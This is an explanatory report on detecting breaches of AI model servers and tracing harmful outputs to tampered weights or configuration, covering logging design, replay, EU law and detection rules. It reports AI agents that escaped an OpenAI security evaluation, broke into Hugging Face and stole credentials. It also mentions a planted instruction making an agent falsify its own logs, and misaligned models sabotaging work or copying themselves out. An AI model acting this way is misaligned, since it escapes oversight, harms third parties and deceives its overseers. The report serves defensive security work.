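# Detecting breaches of AI model servers and tracing downstream harm to a compromised model

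## What a model server is and what an intruder can do to it

A model server is the machine, or more often the cluster of machines, that holds a trained AI model and runs it to answer requests. Chat assistants, coding tools and hospital software send requests to these servers, and the company that sells the product often owns neither the server nor the model. The model consists of weights, which are numbers produced by training that determine what the model does. Operators store them as large files. The serving configuration is everything else that shapes the output, including the standing instructions at the start of a conversation and the choice of which copy of the model answers.

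A model server can be broken into like any other computer. Investigators then have to detect the break-in and find out what the intruder took or changed. This is ordinary computer security work, although the machine is unusual. A separate problem arises when a product that relies on the model fails and someone is harmed. Investigators then have to work out whether the model caused the failure and, if it did, whether anyone had tampered with it.

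### One request through the system

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides an AI data centre into zones for access, computing, data storage and management. When a nurse asks a dosing assistant how much of a drug to give a child, the systems that handle the question are spread across all four zones. Layouts differ, and small operators combine several of the parts described below into one program.

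The question first reaches a gateway, which checks the customer's key, counts the request for billing and passes it inside. An intruder on the gateway can read every customer's questions and answers and collect their keys. With enough control, the intruder can also rewrite answers on their way out, but the gateway does not hold the model's weights.

A router then picks a model version and one of its replicas, the running copies that share the traffic. An intruder who controls the router can send a single customer's requests to a different model without changing any file on the approved machines.

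A serving process on the chosen replica builds the model's input. It puts the system prompt (the standing instructions) before the nurse's question and arranges both in a chat template, which marks who wrote what. If the operator uses adapters, which are small files of extra weights that fit the model to a task, the process loads those too. It also applies the sampling settings, which control how random the choice of each word is. For most purposes, this process is the best foothold an intruder can get, because it reads the conversation, holds the configuration and has access to the hardware.

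The arithmetic happens on graphics processors (GPUs) or similar accelerators. Guo and Tomlinson list model parameters and the key-value cache among the things these chips keep in their fast memory. The cache holds intermediate results for the conversation so far, so the model doesn't have to compute them again for each new word. The model and the nurse's conversation are therefore in the same memory. An intruder who can read that memory may get both, even if the operator encrypts every disk, and one who can write to it could change the running model without changing the stored file. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want accelerators that can block their own host computer from accessing this memory. They point out that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips the isolation still depends on a protected area of the host's processor.

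A replica loads its weights from storage when it starts. An intruder who can read that storage can copy the model, and one who can write to it can replace the model, though the replacement usually takes effect only at the next restart. The model registry, a catalogue that links each model name and version to a file, determines which file the replica loads. Careful operators also record a cryptographic hash of each file in the registry, a short value that changes if any bit of the file changes. But an intruder who can edit the registry can point the approved name at another file and enter that file's hash, so a routine comparison of file and hash will find nothing wrong.

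All of these parts write logs. Access logs record who connected, when, from which address, and what they asked for. Request logs may also hold the prompts and answers. An intruder may want access to these logs to read other people's data and to delete evidence of the intrusion.

### Five outcomes

An intruder with this kind of access can copy the weights, alter them, change the serving configuration, read user data or misuse the computing power. These actions are worth distinguishing because they leave different traces and harm different people.

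Copying a model doesn't change it, so the dosing assistant gives the same answers after the theft as before, and no test of the model will reveal the theft. The traces are reads of the weight files or of GPU memory, and egress, the data that leaves the network. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker of this sort, who already has access to unencrypted weights on the server and has to smuggle them out inside what look like ordinary answers. The thief can use the stolen model to harm other people, but the nurse's patient is no worse off. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, that a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it, which costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly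 750 words). None of the developer's restrictions or monitoring would apply to that copy.

An intruder who alters a model's weights has to write to the files or to memory, which changes their contents. The model's answers change too, though perhaps only for a few inputs. A backdoor, for example, has no effect until a chosen trigger appears. The change affects every product on the server, and it may carry over to any model that someone later trains from those weights.

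An intruder can do similar damage with far less work by altering the serving configuration. One sentence added to the system prompt, instructing the model to round doses up, would affect every patient whose nurse uses the assistant. A check of the weights would miss it because the weights haven't changed. The evidence would be in configuration files, deployment records and router settings. Such a change can take effect within minutes, target a single customer and be reversed before anyone looks, which in some ways makes it harder to investigate than altered weights. For practical purposes, rewriting answers at the gateway is the same kind of attack.

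An intruder who reads user data harms people by exposing their private information, but does not change the model's answers. The intrusion may leave no trace, or it may show up as reads of request logs or memory, or as unusual connections at the gateway. Private information can also leak without an intrusion, so a leak alone does not prove that one happened. *SoK*, a survey of machine-learning governance (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), describes models that memorise items such as credit-card numbers from their training data and later repeat them to users.

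Misuse of computing power means that an intruder runs their own jobs on the operator's GPUs, such as mining cryptocurrency or serving another model. These jobs show up as unfamiliar processes and unexplained load. The operator suffers most of the harm. Users may get slow answers or none, which matters in a hospital, but lost capacity does not in itself make an answer wrong.

So only changes to the weights or the serving configuration can make a product give its users false or dangerous answers. An investigator tracing a bad answer can therefore rule out theft, snooping and stolen computing time as direct causes. If the investigation starts from an intrusion instead, all of these attacks remain possible, because the same access often allows several at once.

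### Noticing an intruder

Intrusion detection works in two basic ways. Signature-based detection compares events on a machine with a list of known indicators of compromise, such as the addresses, file hashes and commands used in earlier attacks. It takes few resources and its alarms are usually justified, but it misses attacks whose indicators are not yet on the list. Anomaly detection raises an alarm when activity departs from normal behaviour. For example, it might flag a maintenance account that reads the weight files for the first time, at three in the morning. It can catch new methods of attack, but it also raises false alarms because honest staff do new things too. Both methods rely heavily on access logs.

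Kutscher (2026) argues in *M-Trends 2026* that fixed lists of indicators are no longer enough, because attackers change their infrastructure quickly and run custom malware in memory. He works for Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which has a commercial interest in this claim. The argument still seems right, at least for an attacker who writes tools for a single target, since no list will include those tools beforehand.

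That kind of attacker is typically an advanced persistent threat (APT), a skilled and well-resourced intruder who stays in a network for a long time and tries to avoid notice. Kutscher reports that the median dwell time, the interval between entry and discovery, was 14 days in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days for espionage and for cases of North Korean IT workers. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise largely to intruders who stay hidden for longer, often in devices at the edge of the network that lack standard monitoring. Dwell times for one piece of malware, BRICKSTORM, came close to 400 days. An organisation that deletes its logs after 90 days, a common policy, would have lost the record of such a break-in about ten months before discovering it.

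Even these medians are probably too low for intrusions in general, because they count only discovered intrusions. RAND wrote that most APTs persist for years before discovery. That seems hard to measure for the same reason, but an operator deciding how long to keep its logs would do better to plan for years than for 14 days.

### How capable the intruder is

The scale usually used to rank attackers also comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks into five "operational capacity" categories by the people, time and money behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions in full.

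| Category | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One, with some limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates; also insiders, who have fewer resources but real access | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
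| OC4 | Leading state institutions, in their standard operations | 100, from varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Each category has a corresponding security level, from SL1 to SL5. An SL3 system, for instance, can likely thwart OC3 attackers. The definition of SL5 is more tentative, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations.

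Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that a single scale is a simplification. The awkward category is OC3, which groups a criminal gang with a disgruntled senior researcher because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. But detecting one has little in common with detecting the other. The gang has to break in, whereas the researcher already has a login, so the researcher's reads of the weight files may match no known attack signature and differ only slightly from normal.

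A larger limit of the 2024 report is that it covers only theft, copying and imitation of the weights, not the model's integrity or availability. An OC2 attacker who can't move terabytes out of a data centre unnoticed may still be able to change one line of a system prompt, if the operator guards its configuration less carefully than its weights. A hospital can therefore learn little about the risk of such changes from an operator's claim to meet SL3.

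Later work has kept the categories and widened the list of things to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply them unchanged to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, considers malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft. He also expects AI models to make attackers with few resources more capable. If he is right, the budget column above will become a less reliable guide over time. Thiergart and colleagues, in a preliminary draft of March 2026, make integrity and availability explicit aims for SL5. They also count a misaligned or compromised AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself to an outside system as an insider threat, though the draft contains no measures specific to it yet. A NIST workshop agenda (2026) lists talks on that draft and on a RAND standard for SL3.

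AI developers also use the levels, but loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that promises controls "generally aligned with RAND SL N". The developer explains that this refers to RAND's goals and principles, not its concrete measures.

### Forward from a breach, backward from a harm

In a forward inquiry, investigators start with a sign of intrusion and determine which machines the intruder reached and when, what the intruder read or changed there, which requests those machines answered in the meantime, and which customers received the answers. An investigation of a known break-in, such as the one at the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, has to begin this way. In a backward inquiry, investigators start with a harm and determine which product gave the bad answer, which model version, replica and configuration produced it,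 what had changed since the product last behaved properly, and who made the change.

*Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (Baggili and Behzadan, 2019) was an early argument that working backward from an AI failure to its cause needs its own discipline. It defined AI forensics as the scientific and legal tools, techniques and protocols for extracting, collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI systems. That evidence may lie in the model's training, the underlying hardware and software, the application around the model or the model itself. The paper is a proposal without a worked case, and it has no separate category for the serving configuration. Its list of questions for an investigation does separate "Did the failure result from malicious actions?" from the sequence of events, two questions that people under pressure tend to treat as one.

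A breach and a harmful output can easily coincide without being connected, as in this constructed example. An operator with ten replicas discovers on 9 March that an intruder has controlled replica 4 since 3 March. On 6 March, a dosing assistant that uses these replicas told a nurse to give a child 440 mg of a drug when the right dose was 200 mg. Although the dates fit and the intruder had the means, the routing log shows that replica 7 answered the question. On 5 March, the assistant's developer had changed a form so that it sent the child's weight in pounds (44) where the model expected kilograms (20). At 10 mg per kilogram, that accounts for the whole error. The child would have received the same dose without an intruder, so the overdose could not have proved a breach either.

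Many model failures happen without an intruder. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point to inputs unlike anything in the training data and to drift, where the world changes but the model stays the same. Baggili and Behzadan mention random bit-flips in memory caused by cosmic rays. An attacker can also cause errors without breaking in, by crafting an input that makes a sound model err and sending it through the gateway as any customer would.

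To connect a breach to a harm, an investigator would have to show that the request that led to the harm passed through the part the intruder had changed, and that the same request gives the right result without the change. In the example, the only evidence for the first point is the routing log, and an intruder who could write to that log could have changed a 4 to a 7.

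## What to record beforehand and how to keep the record trustworthy

The routing log in that example matters less if each replica also keeps its own log. If replica 7 answered the nurse's question, its log should contain an entry for it. An intruder who falsified the routing log would also have to break into replica 7 to create a matching entry there. The operator has to set up the replica logs in advance.

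### Records and the questions they answer

An investigator needs seven kinds of record. It matters which machine writes each one, because whoever controls that machine can falsify the record.

| Record | Written by | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reads of weight files | Storage system | Who opened the model's files, when, and how much did they read? |
| Registry changes | Model registry | Which file did a model name point to on a given day, and who changed it? |
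| Administrator logins | Login service | Who had control of which machines, and from where did they connect? |
| Cluster and cloud audit logs | Cluster manager, cloud provider | Who started or reconfigured a replica, changed a permission or switched off a log? |
| Network flows | Switches and firewalls | Which machines sent data to which addresses, and how much? |
| GPU use | Monitoring software on each host | Were the chips busy when no requests accounted for the work? |
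| Request records | Gateway, router and serving process | What did a user ask, what answered, and what was the answer? |

Most of these are ordinary security logs. Reads of the weight files are commonly missing because cloud storage services often log them only if the customer turns that on. Guidance written for AI systems concentrates on conversations. The baseline in the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) covers inputs and outputs, versions of the system prompt and configuration, tool use, logins, database queries and resource use. It omits weight-file reads and network flows, and the framework by design leaves general incident response to older guides. An operator who followed only this baseline could reconstruct a conversation but would have little evidence about a theft of the weights.

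The request record needs the most design. Here is a constructed one for the overdose.

| Field | Constructed entry | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 March, 14:02:11 UTC | Places the request before or after a change |
| Request identifier | 7c41e0 | Connects the entries of gateway, router, replica and hospital |
| Replica | 7 | Shows whether the request reached a machine the intruder held |
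| Hash of weights and of adapter | 9f3c… and 02be… | Identifies the files, whatever their names |
| Configuration version | 41 | Recovers the system prompt, chat template and routing rules |
| Full prompt with retrieved text | "Weight: 44", plus a page from the hospital's drug list | Shows what the model had to work with |
| Sampling settings and seed | Temperature 0, seed 1183 | Allows someone to run the request again |
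| Output | "Give 440 mg" | Fixes what the nurse saw |
| Tool calls | Calculator: 44 × 10 = 440 | Shows what other software did for the model |

An investigator with this record would see the 44 in the prompt and could ask the developer about units the same day. If the record left out the prompt, the investigator would learn only that an approved model had recommended a dangerous dose.

The prompt field has to include retrieved text because many products search a document store and paste the results into the prompt. An outdated or planted document can change the answer even when nothing is wrong with the model or its configuration. *When the AI lies to its own logs*, an article for incident responders, warns that incomplete retrieval logs can make an attack that uses planted documents untraceable.

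The field list from the Coalition for Secure AI includes the model's name and version but no hash, so an edited registry could go unnoticed. The serving process should compute the hash from the file it loads rather than copy it from the registry. The list also has no field for the replica, and without that field nobody could have cleared replica 4.

Some requests set off a chain of steps, such as a search, a calculation and a call to a second model. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) advises operators to give all the steps in a chain the same identifier, using a tracing framework such as OpenTelemetry. Otherwise an investigator may have every log entry and still not know which ones came from the same request.

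### Why a repeated request can give a different answer

With a full record of a request, investigators can try to replay it, which means running it again under controlled conditions to see whether it produces the same output. Replay can help find the cause of a failure, but it is less reliable than it sounds. In theory, the same prompt should give the same answer every time at temperature zero, the setting with no sampling randomness, because the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word).

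In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd token, 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and the other eight said "New York City".

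The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

Researchers at Thinking Machines found that a language model can answer the same prompt differently depending on how busy the service is. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how many people are using the service. GPU routines divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding and occasionally changes which token scores highest. For language models, the researchers reject the common explanation that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, which shuffles the additions.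 They point out that the same matrix multiplication, run repeatedly on one GPU with the same data, gives the same result to the last bit.

Once one token in a replay differs from the record, the rest of the answer usually differs too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under realistic load. Typically, the two versions matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but almost no tokens matched after it. A replay that departs from the record after a hundred tokens is therefore not evidence of tampering, since an untouched server does the same. A short answer such as a dose will probably replay correctly, unless the model writes out a long chain of reasoning first.

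Exact replay is possible but slower. When Thinking Machines substituted routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers about Feynman matched. The fixed order prevents the GPU from using the fastest method for each batch. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement.

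Later measurements vary widely. Gond and colleagues found that the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used serving program, reduced throughput by 24 to 36% when the server processed a large set of requests. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured losses of up to 74% with order-fixing routines. Both groups propose a method with less overhead, so they had some reason to look for cases where existing methods perform badly.

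An operator can avoid slowing every request by making only some of them exactly repeatable. In SGLang's deterministic mode, a single request that needed exact repeatability slowed a batch of 11 from 931 to about 415 tokens per second. Gond and colleagues' system generates tokens in the ordinary way. For requests marked as needing repeatability, it then checks the tokens in fixed-size groups and regenerates those that differ. With this system, the same batch ran at 911 tokens per second. A hospital supplier could mark only the dosing questions.

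A server's "deterministic" mode may still give different results when the same prompt is run again. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and of vLLM, another common serving program, by comparing the raw scores a model gives every possible next token. Three of four configurations matched in every test with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four had mismatches in every kind of test with Gemma 3 4B. When the server processed a prompt in pieces of different sizes, vLLM's mode matched in none of 90 comparisons. This test is stricter than an investigator needs, because a difference in the last digits of a score usually leaves the answer unchanged. Still, an operator who plans to rely on replay should try it on its own model beforehand.

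Zhao and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the hardware, software and division of the model among GPUs stay the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs can noticeably alter answers, especially in reasoning models. A request record meant for exact replay therefore also needs to include the type and number of GPUs and the exact software version, and the operator has to keep a machine with that configuration available. Above temperature zero, the random numbers must depend on the request's own seed, not its place in the batch.

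*DiFR (2025)* describes how to check recorded outputs against a model without requiring an exact match. The method works best if the operator has logged the seeds. Its token-based version reliably detects a misconfigured model using 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, but it evaluates those tokens as a group, so it can't confirm that a single dosing answer matches the model.

For these reasons, the request record should include the output, even though one could in theory regenerate it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends keeping the raw output for the same reasons.

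### Making changes to the log visible

A log on a compromised server is evidence only if an investigator can tell that nobody has edited it. The simplest method is a hash chain. For each record rᵢ the logging program computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

where H is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash for the previous record, and ‖ means joining the two end to end. Each hash depends on all the records before it. If an intruder changes a 4 to a 7 in record 1,000, then h₁₀₀₀ no longer fits, and anyone who recomputes the chain will find the first mismatch there. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models (2026)* includes a working version for AI systems, with a function that checks the chain and reports the position of the first mismatch.

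The chain alone won't stop an intruder who can write to the whole log. They can edit record 1,000 and recompute every later hash, or delete the last hour of entries, and the chain will still pass the check. Either change can be detected if a recent hash is also stored where the intruder can't reach it. The operator should therefore send the hashes, and preferably the records too, to a separate account with different administrators, where the server can add entries but not change or delete them. An outside timestamping service can also sign each hash together with the time, which makes a forged log hard to backdate.

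How often the hashes leave the server also matters. If they leave once an hour, an intruder who takes over at 2:59 may be able to rewrite everything since 2:00. *NovaFabric (2026)*, which proposes a sealed record for AI agents, attributes the remedy to the cryptographers Schneier and Kelsey. In their scheme, the machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, derives the next key from it and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over at 2:59 finds only the current key and cannot use it to forge the entries from 2:30.

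To check one morning request against that night's final hash in a chain, the hospital would need every later record of the day, including other patients' questions. A Merkle tree lets it check one record without receiving the others. For four records, the logging program hashes each one to get a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄, then hashes these in pairs to get b₁ = H(a₁ ‖ a₂) and b₂ = H(a₃ ‖ a₄), and finally computes the root, H(b₁ ‖ b₂). To prove that the third record is in the tree, the operator gives the hospital that record, a₄ and b₁. The hospital hashes the record to get a₃, hashes a₃ with a₄ to get b₂, hashes b₁ with b₂, and compares the result with the root that the operator published that night.

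The proof took two hashes for four records, and each doubling of the number of records adds one more. In a constructed example with 5 million requests a day, the proof takes about 23 hashes, because 2²² is less than 5 million and 2²³ is more. At 32 bytes per hash, that is less than a kilobyte. *Right to History (2026)* cites a demonstration by Crosby and Wallach in which a proof for a log of 80 million events took 3 KB. The public logs of website certificates work on the same principle and also offer a proof that today's tree contains yesterday's with nothing removed.

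### False and missing entries

These measures don't ensure that an entry is true. An intruder who controls the serving process can make it run one model and log the hash of another, and the chain will preserve the false entry. The intruder can also make the process answer a request without logging it. If an AI agent can write to its own log, the intruder may not need control of the process. *When the AI lies to its own logs* points out that a planted instruction could tell the agent to omit or falsify records. The software around the agent should write the log, and the agent should have no access to it.

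The main protection against false entries is a second record from a machine the intruder doesn't control. Suppose the gateway billed customers for 5,000,000 requests on 6 March, but the replicas logged only 4,999,200. A crash could explain the missing 800, but if the gateway sent all of them to replica 4 on a day without crashes, the investigator has reason to examine that replica. GPU use and network flows allow similar comparisons. These comparisons stop helping when one person can administer the gateway, the replicas and the log storage, as is common at small operators.

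### Full prompts against privacy

Storage is not the main obstacle to keeping full request records. At 8 KB each, the 5 million daily requests in the constructed example take up 40 GB a day, or 7.2 TB over 180 days, which would fit on one large hard disk. The 8 KB figure is a rough middle value. In the two public datasets that Gond and colleagues used, the average prompt and answer total about 500 tokens for chat and 7,200 for scientific articles, or about 2 KB and 29 KB at four characters per token.

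Protecting privacy is harder, because a full log contains everything that nurses typed about their patients, and an intruder who came to read user data would find it all in one place. Microsoft notes in its guidance on responding to AI incidents that privacy defaults such as minimal logging, short retention and anonymised inputs also limit the evidence. It advises organisations to reconcile privacy with the need for evidence before an incident, which is sensible but leaves open how to do it. Many organisations have in effect settled for very short retention. *When the AI lies to its own logs* puts the usual lifetime of relevant data at seven to thirty days, far less time than a typical espionage intrusion stays hidden.

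Meghnagi and colleagues recommend treating interaction logs as archives of sensitive data, with strict access controls, limited retention and redaction where feasible. The advice on redaction is doubtful, because a filter that strips medical details from prompts would have removed the child's weight, which was needed to explain the overdose. Removing names and replacing patient numbers with codes loses much less of the information an investigator needs.

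Keeping different fields for different lengths of time also helps. The time, replica, hashes and configuration version reveal little about a patient, and an investigator needs them to match requests to an old intrusion. If those fields take 500 bytes per request, a year of them takes up about 0.9 TB in the constructed example. The operator could keep them for several years and keep the prompts and outputs for six months, encrypted with a key that two people must jointly release. The operator has to stop scheduled deletion as soon as anyone suspects a breach.

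The operator can delete a prompt without breaking the sealed log if the log contains only the prompt's hash. A short prompt is easy to guess, though, and anyone could confirm a guess by hashing it. The logging program should therefore hash the prompt together with a random number and later delete both. A hospital that kept its own copy of the prompt and the number can still prove what its nurse asked.

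### What EU law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. These are events that help to identify risks, follow a product after its sale and monitor its operation. The article does not generally require full prompts and doesn't mention hashes of weights, so an operator could comply and still lack half the fields in the request record above.

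Article 19, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Six months would still be too short for intrusions as slow as those that used BRICKSTORM.

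These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates. A dosing assistant that counts as a medical device would probably fall under the later date. Some systems already on the market have a grace period.

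Article 19 covers only logs under the provider's control. The company that sells the dosing assistant may hold the prompts and answers, while the operator of the model server holds the replica number and the hash of the weights. The seller's contract should therefore require the operator to store its part of each record under the same request identifier as the seller's part, and to keep it for as long as the seller keeps its own.

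## Spotting an intruder on the server

Intruders have entered model servers through internet-exposed or outdated serving software, stolen credentials, and model files that run code when loaded. These routes leave different traces, and the known cases give operators a fair idea of what to watch for.

### How intruders have got in

Ray is an open-source program that spreads AI work over the machines of a cluster. Anyone who can reach its control page can submit a job containing any command, without logging in. Ray's maintainers intend it only for closed networks, and they answered reports of attacks with advice on configuration instead of a patch. Many operators put it on the internet anyway. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) counted more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers in *ShadowRay 2.0*, up from a few thousand when they described the first attack campaign in March 2024. The count includes some decoys,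 and both researchers work for Oligo, which sells protection against such attacks.

The intruders used Ray's features as designed, so there was no exploit for a signature to match. The best evidence was Ray's own job history, which listed commands that no employee had submitted. The first sent a short request to an outside address, which showed the intruders that the server would run their commands. Later jobs downloaded scripts and ran them on every machine in the cluster. The intruders also added their own login key for the administrator account and scheduled a task that fetched a fresh script every 15 minutes. They opened reverse shells, which are outbound connections from the server that let an intruder type commands on it remotely, and one of these stayed open for 22 hours.

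The intruders mainly wanted to mine cryptocurrency. To avoid attention, they gave their mining programs names that sound like system services, such as "dns-filter", and limited processor use to about 60%. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use while 23.9 GB of GPU memory was occupied, so an operator who checked only the dashboard would have missed the miner. Lumelsky and Elbaz also found companies' own models on some machines. The intruders could have copied them, but there is no evidence in the article that they did.

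Operators may have less than a day to fix a newly published flaw. On 21 April 2026, GitHub published a flaw in LMDeploy, a serving program for models that accept images. According to the maintainers' advisory, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), LMDeploy would fetch an image from any address a user supplied, including addresses inside the operator's network. The security company Sysdig recorded the first attack 12 hours and 31 minutes after publication, on one of its honeypots (decoy servers set up to attract attackers). In eight minutes, the attacker used the image loader to probe databases on the internal network and the cloud provider's metadata service, which can give out login credentials. An attack like this needs no shell or new file, but it leaves image addresses in the request log that point inside the network, and connections from the serving process to machines it has never contacted.

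Two vLLM flaws from 2026 could have let an attacker run code on the server. One was in how vLLM processes video. Orca Security, another vendor, knew of no confirmed attacks when that flaw became public. An attack through it would probably show up as a serving process that crashes or starts a command right after a video request. The other flaw let a malicious model from Hugging Face run code, but only if the operator had started Python in an optimised mode, according to *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. Ollama and NVIDIA's Triton, two other serving programs, have also had serious flaws.

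In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from a security evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. According to a summary of the published accounts by Elastic, a company that sells detection software, the agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face machine reveal local files, including passwords and keys, and then run the agents' code. They collected more credentials there and used them to move into several internal clusters between 9 and 13 July. The machine processed datasets and did not serve a model, but a model server holds similar credentials. A login with a stolen credential looks valid in the log except for its circumstances, such as an address the account has never used or a program that suddenly checks its own permissions.

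Model files can carry an attack because pickle, a Python format that many models still use, can contain instructions that the computer runs as it loads the file. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a file on Hugging Face that posed as a Qwen2 language model but contained only a command to open a reverse shell. Its size alone was enough to raise suspicion before anyone loaded it, because a model of that description needed about 300 MB of weights and the file was 10.2 KB. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the site's scanners had flagged it.

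### Signals on a machine with one job

A serving process has a narrow job of loading weights, receiving requests and returning answers. If it starts a shell or contacts a new website, that is a strong sign of an intrusion, though the same events would mean little on a programmer's laptop. In July 2026, Elastic published a list of its detection rules that match the steps of the Hugging Face intrusion. The table pairs some of these rules with innocent causes that an operator would have to rule out. Kubernetes is the program that many operators use to manage a cluster.

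| Signal | Example from Elastic's rules | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| The serving process starts a shell or a download tool | Suspicious Child Execution via Web Server | A health check, or a product that lets the model run code |
| A program reads a credential for the first time | Service Account Token or Certificate Read | A software update |
| One account reads many stored secrets in quick succession | Kubernetes Rapid Secret GET Activity Against Multiple Objects | A deployment tool |
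| A credential comes into use from a second address | AWS Access Token Used from Multiple Addresses | A move to another network |
| A newly created program looks up an outside address | DNS Request by Recently Created Executable | A new monitoring tool |
| An unusual program reads the weight files | None in the list | A new backup program |

Elastic sells the product that contains these rules. It chose them after the event from public accounts, gives no false-alarm rates, and does not claim that they cover everything the agents tried. The list is still a reasonable starting point because most of the rules detect what an intruder does, not a particular tool. Elastic advises operators to keep the rules on even for trusted programs, which makes sense here because a compromised serving process is a trusted program.

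Operators have to write their own alert rule for reads of model weight files. The rule can be simple on a production server, where only the serving process, the deployment tool and the backup program normally need those files. A read by any other program should trigger an alert, as should a read by a serving process long after it finished loading its model. The rule works less well on a research cluster, where dozens of people open weight files every day.

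A list of known hostile addresses would have been little use against the agents at Hugging Face, because they passed commands and data through ordinary public services, including text-sharing sites and datasets on Hugging Face itself. A list of permitted destinations is stricter and suits a server that has few reasons to contact outside addresses. But if the server downloads its models from Hugging Face, that site will be on the list, and commands hidden in a dataset there would get through. Measuring how much data leaves the server is a separate check, useful mainly for detecting the theft of weights.

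The same responders noticed that the agents had habits they thought unlikely in a careful human. The agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed a skilful step with a malformed command, and left the names of benchmark tasks in their searches. Elastic recommends using these habits only as context for other alerts, because a clumsy human attacker could show most of them.

The rules in the table detect only activity that is visible outside the serving process. An intruder who runs code inside that process, reads conversations from its memory and sends them out disguised as normal answers would trigger none of the rules.

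### Decoy model files

A canary is a decoy that nobody has reason to touch, so any use of it is suspicious. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* explains how to make one out of a model. The operator adds a few lines of code to a pickle file, gives it an attractive name such as "super_secret_model.pkl", and leaves it in private storage. When someone loads the file, the code looks up a hostname unique to that decoy. The domain name system (DNS), which translates hostnames into network addresses, routes the lookup to the canary service's server, which raises the alarm. The model otherwise works as before, so the person who loaded it may notice nothing.

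The thief's computer can trigger the alarm long after the file has left the operator's network. Each decoy has its own hostname, so the operator also learns which storage location the file came from.

The canary can miss an intruder because its code runs only when someone loads the file on a machine that can make DNS lookups. Copying the decoy triggers nothing, nor does loading it offline or with a restricted loader that refuses to run extra code. The intruder could also scan the file first without setting off the canary, because static scanners read a file without running it. NVIDIA's example uses exec, a standard Python command for running code, and all four static scanners that Ali and Case tested recognised a plain call to exec.

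NVIDIA recommends safetensors, a format that holds weights and no code, as the safer choice for real models. If an operator has followed that advice, a lone pickle file will look out of place among the others, and a safetensors decoy cannot run code to alert the operator. The operator can instead set the storage system to raise an alert whenever anyone reads the decoy. This detects the copying itself and works for any format, although the operator has to exempt the backup program.

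### Running a model file to see what it does

Static scanners often fail because an attacker can replace a suspicious command with a less familiar one that does the same thing. Two systems published in 2026 instead run the model file on an isolated machine and record its system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things such as open a file or connect to a network.

Ali and Case's ModelShield loads the model and gives it an artificial input. The surrounding software also makes thousands of system calls, so ModelShield labels the ones the model caused, including those from any programs the model starts. It then compares their sequence with 195 attack patterns. In one pattern, the model reads a private login key, connects to an outside address and sends data over that connection. Some patterns also require the amount sent to match the amount read, which prevents a false alarm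 when a model reads a system file and separately downloads its weights.

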